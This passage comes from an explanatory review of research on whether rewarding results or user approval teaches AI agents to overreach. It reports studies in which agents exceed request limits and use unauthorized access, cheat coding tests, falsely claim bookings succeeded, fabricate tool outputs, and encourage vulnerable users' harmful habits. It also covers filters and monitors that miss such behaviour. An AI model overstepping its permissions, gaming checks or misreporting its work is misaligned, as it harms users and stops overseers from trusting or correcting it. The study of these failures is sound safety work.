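The people who decided case by case approved 94% of the required actions, so they were clearly reading the prompts. Some of their approvals of overreach were also sensible. If a person reads that the agent wants to add $12 of insurance and agrees, they have widened the authorization scope before the agent acts, so the purchase is overreach only relative to the original request.

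Approvals that contradicted people's own earlier answers are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle specific actions. When rule writers were later prompted about 56 overreach actions they had said an assistant should never take, they approved 24. Prompt fatigue doesn't easily explain why rule writers approved more than the case-by-case group, since they saw about 11 prompts each and that group saw 18. Rule writers may have felt that choosing "ask" had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so a company that asked them about this would not have learned that one group let through one and a half times as much overreach as another.

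Developers who use coding agents face many permission prompts, often written as technical commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

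Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than people working on their own code. Even so, 13.6% is far below the roughly 60% of overreach that people refused in the simulated day when they decided case by case. Plain descriptions of consequences may explain part of the difference, and so may the participants having no job other than supervising the agent. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so the same people can be quite critical when they consider a whole course of action.

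Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That seems fair, although people who dislike working this way may also be less likely to reach 750 sessions.

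By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Users in this mode can still stop the agent if they happen to see it open a credential file. Otherwise, if they learn of the login at all, they learn of it after they have the report, when outcome bias can affect their judgment.

### Objections that a rating may miss

Good results do not always lead people to approve of what an agent did. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, including how successful the task was, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

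The students disliked it when the agent acted without first showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the output as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. The students reacted most strongly when the agent emailed a professor. Trust fell to an average of 3.10, the lowest for any task, and the wish for the agent to ask first reached 4.65. They did not react the same way when the agent checked whether an assignment was ready to submit, although a mistake could have hurt their grade. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people object most to actions they cannot undo and others can see.

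This is evidence against the idea that users forgive anything that works, but it comes from a small group of students who were new to such agents. It is also debatable whether sending the email was overreach, since the task was to draft *and send* a message. The students seem to have objected more to the missing preview than to an act they hadn't requested. Users might react more mildly to an agent that logs in as an administrator, because that leaves nothing for a professor to read.

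How much the regret would affect training depends on what the company asks users. A student in the study who considered the email successful but trusted the agent less could report both on separate scales, and didn't have to combine them in a single thumbs-up. A user might also click thumbs-up and then stop giving the agent access to email, so the lost trust would appear in later usage but not in the rating.

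*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an experimental design that separates the two judgments more cleanly. Participants review simulated week-long records of an agent's work. In one record, the agent repeatedly acts without the prior approval the user requires, and in another it respects the user's preference throughout. The final outcomes are correct in both. At three points in the week, participants rate their trust in the agent and, separately, whether it intervened to an appropriate degree. Comparing ratings of the two records can show how much a breach lowers trust when the work turns out well. The earlier illustration had to assume a similar deduction.

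Every outcome in that design is correct, so it cannot test whether a good result makes people more lenient about the breach. Testing that would require records of agents with and without permission, with both successful and failed work in each case. The investment experiment comes closest, but its agents were people. None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings it collected, so they don't show how much even a strong bias among raters would change an agent's behaviour.

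## Training experiments that reward the result

Researchers can study how training changes an agent without collecting any ratings. One program computes the reward from the finished work, another searches the record of each episode for broken rules, and the researchers compare how often the agent breaks them before and after training. These experiments provide evidence about the last claim in the chain, that training makes overreach more frequent. Because the reward is automatic, the experiments can't show what people would have approved.

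*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) describes an early attempt, the 2023 Machiavelli benchmark, a collection of text adventure games that reward an agent for reaching goals in the story. Labels on more than 570,000 scenes record harms to other characters. Agents trained to maximize reward behaved less morally, and did less to avoid gaining power, than agents that picked actions at random. Random play is a weak comparison, though, and part of the harm came from the task rather than from how the agent pursued it, because some of the goals are themselves harmful. One game, for example, rewards killing a named character.

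### Tasks in which breaking the rule pays

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen gives an agent legitimate work, states the rules in the instructions, and compares the trained agent with the same model before training. In the main task, the agent can run a list of computing jobs locally or send them to an external service. The instructions limit the number of external requests, but the service keeps accepting them beyond that limit. The reward measures work actually completed, so an agent that exceeds the limit delivers more of what the user wanted. In this way it resembles the agent that used the administrator's login and produced a correct report.

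Shen keeps only tasks that meet two conditions. The agent must be able to reach the basic goal within the rules, which Shen confirms by executing a run that does so. And some violation must earn more than any compliant strategy. With V for the reward, and Shen's T and C(c) for all possible runs and the compliant ones, the second condition is

highest V within C(c) < highest V in the rest of T

Shen counts a violation as profitable only if it earns more reward than the best compliant run could. Where that maximum is hard to compute, Shen calculates an upper limit for it and then executes a violating run that exceeds the limit. A separate count of all violations includes careless slips that bring no advantage.

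The condition compares the best possible runs, but GRPO compares the runs a model produces. If the model wastes its extra requests, training discourages the violations. So the condition guarantees that a violation can earn a higher reward, but not that the model will learn to commit it.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with GRPO in two ways. One version received only the reward for work. The other also received Shen's fixed penalty for any episode with a violation, even one that the agent later put right. A compliant strategy is then the best one available if

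penalty > highest V outside the rules − highest V within the rules

Shen set the penalty at 1, far more than some tasks needed. In one task, the best compliant run earned 0.87 and a violating run earned 0.91, a gap of 0.04. Shen's program caught every violation, but a check that caught only one in 20 would still impose an average penalty of 0.05, which is larger than that gap. Tasks in which a violation raises the reward more would need a better check or a larger penalty.

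### More work and more violations

Shen tested the models on 24 request-limit tasks. Each task had a restricted version and a version with a larger allowance, with the same job and scoring in both. Each model attempted each version twice, giving 48 attempts per model and condition.

| Request-limit tasks | Before training | Trained on results | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
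| Profitable violation, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Verified work, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Verified work, larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the basic goal in every restricted attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from violations. Training on results made profitable violations more than five times as common, even though the instructions always stated the limit.

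The same training also made the agent better at its job. With the larger allowance, where heavy use of the service broke no rule, verified work rose from 0.834 to 0.999. A developer who tested the agent only on such tasks would see it improve and notice no problem. Under the tight allowance, the agent trained on results completed 0.908 of the work, while the agent trained with the penalty completed 0.689. No person rated either agent, but someone judging by output alone would have had good reason to prefer the one trained on results.

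With the penalty, the agent still made use of a larger allowance when it had one. In one pair of attempts at the same task, it made 9 external requests under the tight allowance and 17 under the larger one, and its work score rose from 0.708 to 1.000 without a violation. It broke the limit in 4 of the 48 restricted attempts, even though the penalty outweighed anything it could gain from a violation. A penalty above the threshold changes which strategy is best, but the model still has to learn that strategy.

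Rewarding the result had a different effect when the agent could influence the measurement. In a repair task, the reward depended on validation reports, and the agent could raise its score without finishing the repair. Before training, 1 of 48 restricted attempts contained a profitable violation, and after training on results, all 48 did. Even with wider permission, real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208. A user who later ran the software would probably notice this failure, so users' reactions might correct it. Those reactions are less likely to correct the request-limit violations, because in that case the agent actually does the work.

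Training may make a violation common even if the model rarely tries it beforehand. Shen looked at nine request-limit tasks on which the original model had committed no violations in four attempts each. After training that rewarded results, the model committed profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts at the same tasks. The short test before training did not predict this. The original model might have broken the limit if given more attempts, and it may also have carried the habit over from other training tasks.

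### A minority of tasks is enough

Shen built these conflicts deliberately, and ordinary training data presumably contain fewer of them. To test how much this matters, Shen trained two models on the same 64 cases. In the first model's training, every case had a tight allowance, and violating it earned a higher reward. In the second's, only a quarter of the cases were set up this way, and the rest allowed the heavier use.

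After the same amount of training, the first model committed profitable violations in 81.3% of restricted request-limit attempts and the second in 18.8%. The second model's safe completion rate was 70.8%, close to the original model's 72.9% in the paired test. A developer who checked at this point might have concluded that the mixture was harmless.

Further training contradicted that impression. After 128 updates with conflicts in a quarter of the tasks, the rate of profitable violations reached 97.9% on the request-limit task and 83.3% on a second task, in which the agent divides a limited resource between periods. The run used 256 training tasks with eight attempts at each, so a violation could be profitable in only about 500 attempts.

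The other three quarters of the training did little to discourage heavy use of the service, because the allowance was larger and the same use earned full reward without breaking a rule. An agent could do well on every task by ignoring the limit. Real training data would also include tasks in which an unauthorized step spoils the result, and those would discourage overreach. The experiment shows that agents can learn to overreach even when the limit conflicts with the reward in only a minority of tasks, but it doesn't establish what percentage would be safe in a company's own data.

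There is little data on how often real training sets contain such conflicts. The closest figures concern coding tasks whose tests accept wrong answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 episodes that had passed their tests, taken from the data behind an open coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and other AI reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. In a second public training set, it was 5.4%. A wrong fix is not the same as an unauthorized one, and Rajan did not measure the effects of training on these episodes. But the figures show that people who assemble training data in good faith still reward some work they would reject on inspection.

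The number of openings an agent finds also depends on how capable it is. Rajan asked AI models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 standard coding tasks without properly solving the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. If the same holds for permissions, a stronger agent may find several ways to gain reward by violating them in an environment where a weaker agent finds none.

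### What carries over to other rules

To test whether the agent had only memorized one way around one limit, Shen ran the same models on 24 new request-limit tasks with different allowances and wording. Across the restricted versions, the original model committed profitable violations in 10 of 288 attempts, the model trained on results in 135, and the model trained with the penalty in 1. The pattern was similar under a rule absent from training, which gave each account its own allowance and forbade transfers between accounts: the counts were 15, 75 and 3 out of 96.

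Shen then tested the models on a different kind of rule. In a release workflow, the agent must publish correct work with up-to-date test evidence and a valid approval. Partway through, the owner changes the validation rule, which makes the existing evidence out of date even though the work hasn't changed. All the models produced correct work every time, but the original model completed the workflow safely in 67.2% of attempts, the model trained on results in 53.1%, and the model trained with the penalty in 89.1%. Training on request limits and resource allocation thus also affected compliance with rules about evidence, which fell when the reward was based on results and rose when it included the penalty.

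Violations spread less consistently than compliance did. When Shen combined changing evidence rules with permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored, the model trained on results did slightly better than the original (45.3% safe completion against 42.2%), and training with the penalty raised the figure only to 56.3%. Protection learned on the repair task carried over only partly to the resource task. Of 62 restricted attempts there, 28 contained a profitable violation after training on results and 17 after training with the penalty, compared with 20 before training. The count for all violations was 39 both before training and after training with the penalty.

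One of these workflows resembles approval given afterwards. An agent prepares a release and submits it for review. The reviewer's approval changes what evidence the agent must supply and what it must commit to before publishing, so an agent that treats the approval as permission to go ahead breaks the new requirements. The model trained on results completed this workflow safely in 27.1% of attempts, and the model trained with the penalty did so in 62.5%. Both did almost all of the work correctly (0.992 and 0.998).

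### Removing a learned violation

Penalizing violations from the start worked better than trying to train them away later. Shen took one model that had already learned to break limits and continued its training in two ways, with and without the penalty. On the request-limit task, 44 of 48 restricted attempts contained a violation after more training on results alone, and 34 (about 70%) did after training with the penalty. On the resource task, the counts were 43 and 31. The penalty barely reduced the agent's performance on permitted work. The model trained with the penalty from the beginning broke the request limit in 8.3% of attempts, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in length and test tasks. Still, a company that discovers a month late that it trained on a bad batch of thumbs-ups shouldn't expect a short round of corrective training to undo the effect.

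Other training experiments support penalties, with some conditions. *RLVP* used administration and customer-service tasks with rules, such as reading a record before changing it, that an agent can break and still complete the task. Agents trained only on results solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every episode, and adding a penalty brought violations close to zero. The paper compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show whether result-only training created the violations or just failed to remove them.

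On a benchmark of real command-line tasks in the same work, agents trained with a penalty averaged 0.66 harmful actions per episode, compared with 3.71 for agents trained on results alone. Both groups solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so it is unclear how the penalty would affect an agent that usually succeeds. Training with only the penalty, and no reward for success, failed completely because the safest course was to do nothing. The method also relied on a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour to start with, so that there was some compliance to reward.

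*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also tested penalties and other remedies on Qwen3-4B in a coding environment and a medical conversation environment. With the best remedies, the model performed about as well as one trained in an environment with no exploit.

Shen's tests counted violations with the same kind of check that had supplied the penalty, so a model could have learned to comply only where it expects a check. OpenAI reports that several leading models have, unprompted, reasoned explicitly during training about what would satisfy the grader. Shen's results on new kinds of rules make such a narrow habit less likely, but those tests all used environments built by the same method.

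### Coding agents that learn to cheat on tests

Most research on result-only rewards concerns coding agents that pass tests without solving the problem. These cases are less like the nightly report, because the user doesn't get working software. But the research shows whether reward can override a rule in larger models and more realistic tasks.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They then measured cheating on separate programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by gaming the tests. The model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks mostly did not have this effect, which suggests that the exploitable rewards caused it.

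The researchers also tried to prevent cheating by first training some models to follow a written set of principles, including a rule never to game an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on the coding tasks. Devoting about a quarter of each training step to rewarding them for following the principles did not reduce the cheating, perhaps because those exercises were single questions and the cheating took place during long coding sessions. On short writing and text exercises, which looked different from the coding tasks, these models cheated about half as often as the model without training on the principles. Shen put the rule in the instructions, while Khursheed and colleagues trained it into the model. In both cases, rewarding the model for breaking the rule largely overrode it on the rewarded tasks.

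In a related experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end, 92% of the protected models' harmful answers came after reasoning that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the unprotected model. An agent rewarded for overreach might similarly keep its rule about staying within its authorization but learn to interpret that authorization more broadly, so that "get it running" comes to include using the administrator's login. This would be hard to distinguish from legitimate learning about implied permission, which approval can also produce.

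Models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat on others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models learned first from examples and then from reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task with exploitable scoring. On an unrelated programming benchmark, where cheating takes a different form, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cheating rate rose from 4% to 41%, partly because of the examples. The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer in Qwen3-8B, which cheated in 3% of cases after the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

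These models, like Shen's, are small by current standards, but larger ones can learn the same behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks, and both models reliably learned to cheat and kept cheating in environments with a different structure. Shen points out that stronger models may start out safer and handle simple rules more reliably, and that no one has run matched experiments on whether the increase caused by training grows or shrinks with model size.

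Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that when models learned reward hacking in production coding environments, it led to misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same effect outside production training and found some of it, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Neither Yudelson and Ivanov nor Khursheed and colleagues found severe misbehaviour of this wider kind. It is therefore still unclear whether cheating makes a model generally worse. There is much more consistent evidence that rewarded cheating becomes more common and appears in new coding tasks.

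### When rewarding success reduces violations

Training on successful results can also make an agent break fewer rules. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) studied agents that handle banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them with planted text. Yu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own successful episodes without checking whether they followed the rules. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% in a single training run.

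Selecting for success also selected for compliance, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions often fails to finish the user's task. Only 71 of the 570 successful training episodes, about 12%, contained a violation, and in 26 of those the checking program had wrongly refused something the task required. This kind of training generally raises the violation rate when violations are more common in successful episodes than in all episodes, and lowers it when they are less common. Shen's tasks guarantee that a violation can be rewarded, whereas violations in Yu's tasks usually weren't.

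Before training on user approval, a company could run the same test on it by comparing how often overreach occurs in approved episodes and in all episodes. The company would need to identify overreach reliably, but only in a sample of episodes.

The definition of success matters too. In airline-service tasks that Yu also used, the program compares the whole final database with the correct one, a more thorough check than most users make. An unauthorized change therefore usually makes the episode fail, and only 11 of 341 successful episodes broke a rule.

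Overreach can also increase without training. Pan gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated tools that returned errors, and both models took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors, even though the models themselves did not change. An agent that meets more access barriers in a new workplace may therefore overstep more often even if no user gives it a thumbs-up.

Tracing a deployed model's behaviour back to its training is also difficult for the company that trained it. After four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched their training for the source of one fault involved, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. Adding more training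 environments aimed at good conduct reduced the tendency. Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. The search did not cover the second fault Anthropic identified, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task, which is closer to overreach.

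## Training experiments in which approval is the signal

In Shen's experiments, a program calculated the reward, so it didn't depend on anyone's approval. Other researchers have trained models on real or simulated approval. Most of their experiments measure false or flattering answers rather than unauthorized actions, and the approval usually comes from AI models standing in for people.

### Simulated thumbs-ups

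Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) imitated a thumbs-up button most closely, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that had already had safety training, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second AI model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only single responses marked good or bad.

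Because these labels are relative, a sixteenth of the conversations in a round would get a thumbs-up even if all of them were honest, so training can pick up slight differences in what users like to hear.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | To hide the failure |
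| Advice | Is unsure about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model mostly behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour developed within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

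### The booking that never happened

The booking setting is the most relevant to agents because the model acts through a tool and the user cannot see the tool calls. In one example, a user wants a restaurant table for an anniversary. The reservation system returns an error and an instruction not to provide false information. The trained model tells the user it has booked the table for Friday at 7:30.

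Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned an error, so the model learned to avoid mentioning errors. Sometimes it claimed success, and at other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea or asked for more details as if it had not yet tried to book. A user who clicks thumbs-up for a booking that was never made has been misled, like the user of the nightly-report agent.

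Williams and colleagues also let trained models write out their reasoning before answering. After a failed search for flights to Bali, one model planned to make the user feel confident about the trip and added, "Mentioning the error is not helpful." Williams and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, the Bali example resembles what Khursheed and colleagues saw when models rewarded for breaking a rule began to reason that the rule did not apply.

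The simulated users disliked hearing about errors and the tool never worked, so the model was never rewarded for honesty. The experiment shows what a model learns if users punish bad news, but not how often real users do so. If most bookings succeeded, the model would have less to gain from lying.

Agents also report false successes for other reasons. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested finished models under pressure, reports that GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return goods bought on Amazon in one task. The model ran into login and software errors and completed no return, but it made up tool outputs and return numbers and reported success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) offers two explanations for such reports. Training teaches models to give fluent, complete-looking answers, and a failed tool call often appears only as a short message that is easy to miss. These habits cannot account for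 the increase that Williams and colleagues found, because they compared the same model before and after training. But a false report from a deployed agent does not by itself show that users' approval taught it to lie.

### When only a few users reward the behaviour

Because not every therapy user would reward encouragement to gamble, Williams and colleagues mixed two groups of simulated users. One group rewarded sound advice, while the other rewarded harmful encouragement and was described in the model's background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating almost everyone else properly.

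The word "gullible" is a rather obvious hint, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the only cue was the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster than before. In another, both groups began with identical messages, and the model had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these follow-ups were exploitable, so the results don't show that a model could learn to target exploitable users from an arbitrary cue if they made up only 2% of users.

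This suggests that an agent could learn to exceed its permissions with some users without becoming reckless in general. If users who never open a log reward the agent for using the administrator's login, and users who do open it object, the agent could learn to use the login only for people who seem unlikely to look. If there were few such people, the average rate of overreach would barely change. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues tested their own models, standard measures of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often did not change. For the therapy model trained with 2% exploitable users, they matched the original model's.

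### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tested two common precautions, and both helped less than they expected. The first was mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour declined only a little. But the models scored better on the standard tests, which could make a developer think the precaution had worked.

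Then they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that turned rejected conversations into thumbs-downs. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and two things went wrong.

In the booking setting, the filtering model's input included the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception. The trained model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. A filter that removes every episode with an administrator's login might likewise let a model learn a less obvious way around the access problem.

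In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline conversations that the filter accepted, and it went further in the direction that users rewarded. This is the more worrying failure for a company that plans to delete overreach from its approved episodes, because even after nearly perfect deletion, the remaining episodes could still favour agents that push at the limits of their permission.

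### Real people who accept wrong answers

Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, but an older experiment had people evaluate the trained models' output. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long texts and the other to write programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on people's judgments. The reward for answers came from models of human judgment, including one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two answers. To set the reward for programs, the researchers first watched how students checked code. The students wrote about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

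People then judged the answers, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Wen and colleagues measured how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer in cases where the original and trained models were both wrong. For questions, acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the reward built from Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with a task-specific reward model. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

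The evaluators put slightly more effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the original model's) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

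When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The weak reward was therefore an important cause of the misleading behavior, which the extra training alone does not explain. The evaluators judged only correctness and did not have to decide whether the model was allowed to do something, but a user who checks that a report's totals are right makes the same kind of limited check.

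### Rating after the consequences

If users misjudge work because they rate it too early, collecting ratings later should help. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. The customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about each product because only the chatbot could see the details. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out what the purchase was like. During training, an AI model played the customer and simulated the outcome of each purchase.

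The researchers scored each decision by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. Their argument for waiting comes down to the difference between two averages:

immediate value = average score over the outcomes the customer expects

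hindsight value = average score over simulated outcomes of what the customer chose

The chatbot can raise the immediate value just by making the customer more optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by getting the customer to choose better. In an invented example, a customer is 90% sure that a television is 8K and the cheapest of its kind. The immediate value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the television is not 8K, the hindsight value is −1.

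As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and true value fell below zero. For instance, the chatbot learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained chatbots.

| Result with real shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
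|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning about the purchase (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed shoppers only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled them and one that didn't.

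Approval that comes late can still be useful. The hindsight ratings produced a better chatbot than the immediate ones because the extra time revealed the relevant fact. Waiting would also expose the false restaurant booking, at the latest when the couple arrived.

Waiting would help much less with the administrator's login. After a month of punctual reports, the user knows more about the result but still doesn't know how the agent got access. Because of outcome bias, the good reports might even make the user more forgiving on finding out. Waiting would help if the login led to a leak within that month, but most unauthorized steps may never cause visible harm.

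The wording of the question matters too. Shoppers rated their satisfaction and could keep or return what they had bought. To learn what users think of the login, a company would have to show it to them and ask whether the agent should have used it.

### When the agent supplies the account

A user who doesn't read logs depends on what the agent says it did. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examines 1,081 episodes in which open models broke a rule after reading the fact that made the action forbidden. When the agent asked for permission only after acting, 70% of its reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. Much of that difference comes from which models and tasks were involved, but with those held constant, false reports were still 2.8 times as likely when the agent asked afterwards. This weakens the case for having agents seek approval after acting, because users would often be approving an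 act the agent had misdescribed.

The same work examined older commercial models on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents made 227 changes that broke company policy. Before 26% of these, the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. This did not happen before any of the 667 permitted changes. Because the tests used finished models, they don't show whether earlier approval encouraged the false statements.

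### Approval that works without training

An agent can also react to approval it reads about while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

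When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its status, the odds of copying it were about 22 times as high when it was marked accepted as when it was rejected, unmarked or later overturned. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do so, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and were not told this. An agent that expects users to rate only the finished report might therefore overreach even before it is trained on their ratings.

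But approval cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected or penalized. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. After seeing the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 34% of the next agents cheated. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalized the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

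Vaid suggests that agents also learn a method from the record. Every honest program failed the faulty test, and the teammate's cheat showed agents a program that passed. Among lone agents, seeing a working cheat with no name or label attached raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents therefore seem to learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejected cheat still shows them how. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test instead of copying the cheat in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one.

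These experiments did not change the models' weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the effect was correspondingly short-lived. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

For the same reason, the weak effect of rejection should not be generalized to training. A rejected cheat stays in a shared record, where other agents can copy it, whereas a thumbs-down in training directly makes the behaviour less likely. The finding is more relevant to agents that share a memory. If a company stores rejected episodes where other agents can read them, those agents may pick up the cheat even though it was marked as rejected.

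### No direct test

A direct test would involve having real users rate finished episodes that contain known overreach, training an agent on those ratings, and measuring how often the agent overreaches. No one appears to have published such an experiment, at least among research papers since mid-2025.

Existing work covers parts of the process by which approval could teach agents to overreach. Williams and colleagues ran the whole cycle from ratings to changed behaviour, but with simulated users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* had real people judge seven known acts of overreach in a simulated day, but they judged each one beforehand, and no agent learned from their answers.

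Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to testing approval as a training signal in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. They rewarded three small models for correct answers only, and use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% of episodes to over 99%. When a reward model scored the agents' replies to users who asked about hidden mistakes or motives, deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model, but fell from 81% to 77% in another and from 69% to 31% in the third.

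## Experiments that give feedback on the steps

A score for the finished report rewards the agent's use of the administrator's login along with everything else it did, so an obvious remedy is to score each step separately. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made the first full comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using school mathematics problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Feedback on steps had little effect on how often the model got the right answer, but more on how it reached its answers.

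### Correct answers from faulty steps

One version of the model learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and it got 23.5% of the problems wrong. Another learned to imitate people's full written solutions and got 22.3% wrong.

People then read solutions with correct answers and looked for mistakes in the reasoning. When reinforcement learning had rewarded only the answer, 12.4% of these solutions contained a faulty step in the best case, compared with 3.8% when it had used people's judgments of individual steps. In one faulty solution, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" while working out how many face masks someone uses in two days, but still reached the correct answer, 12.

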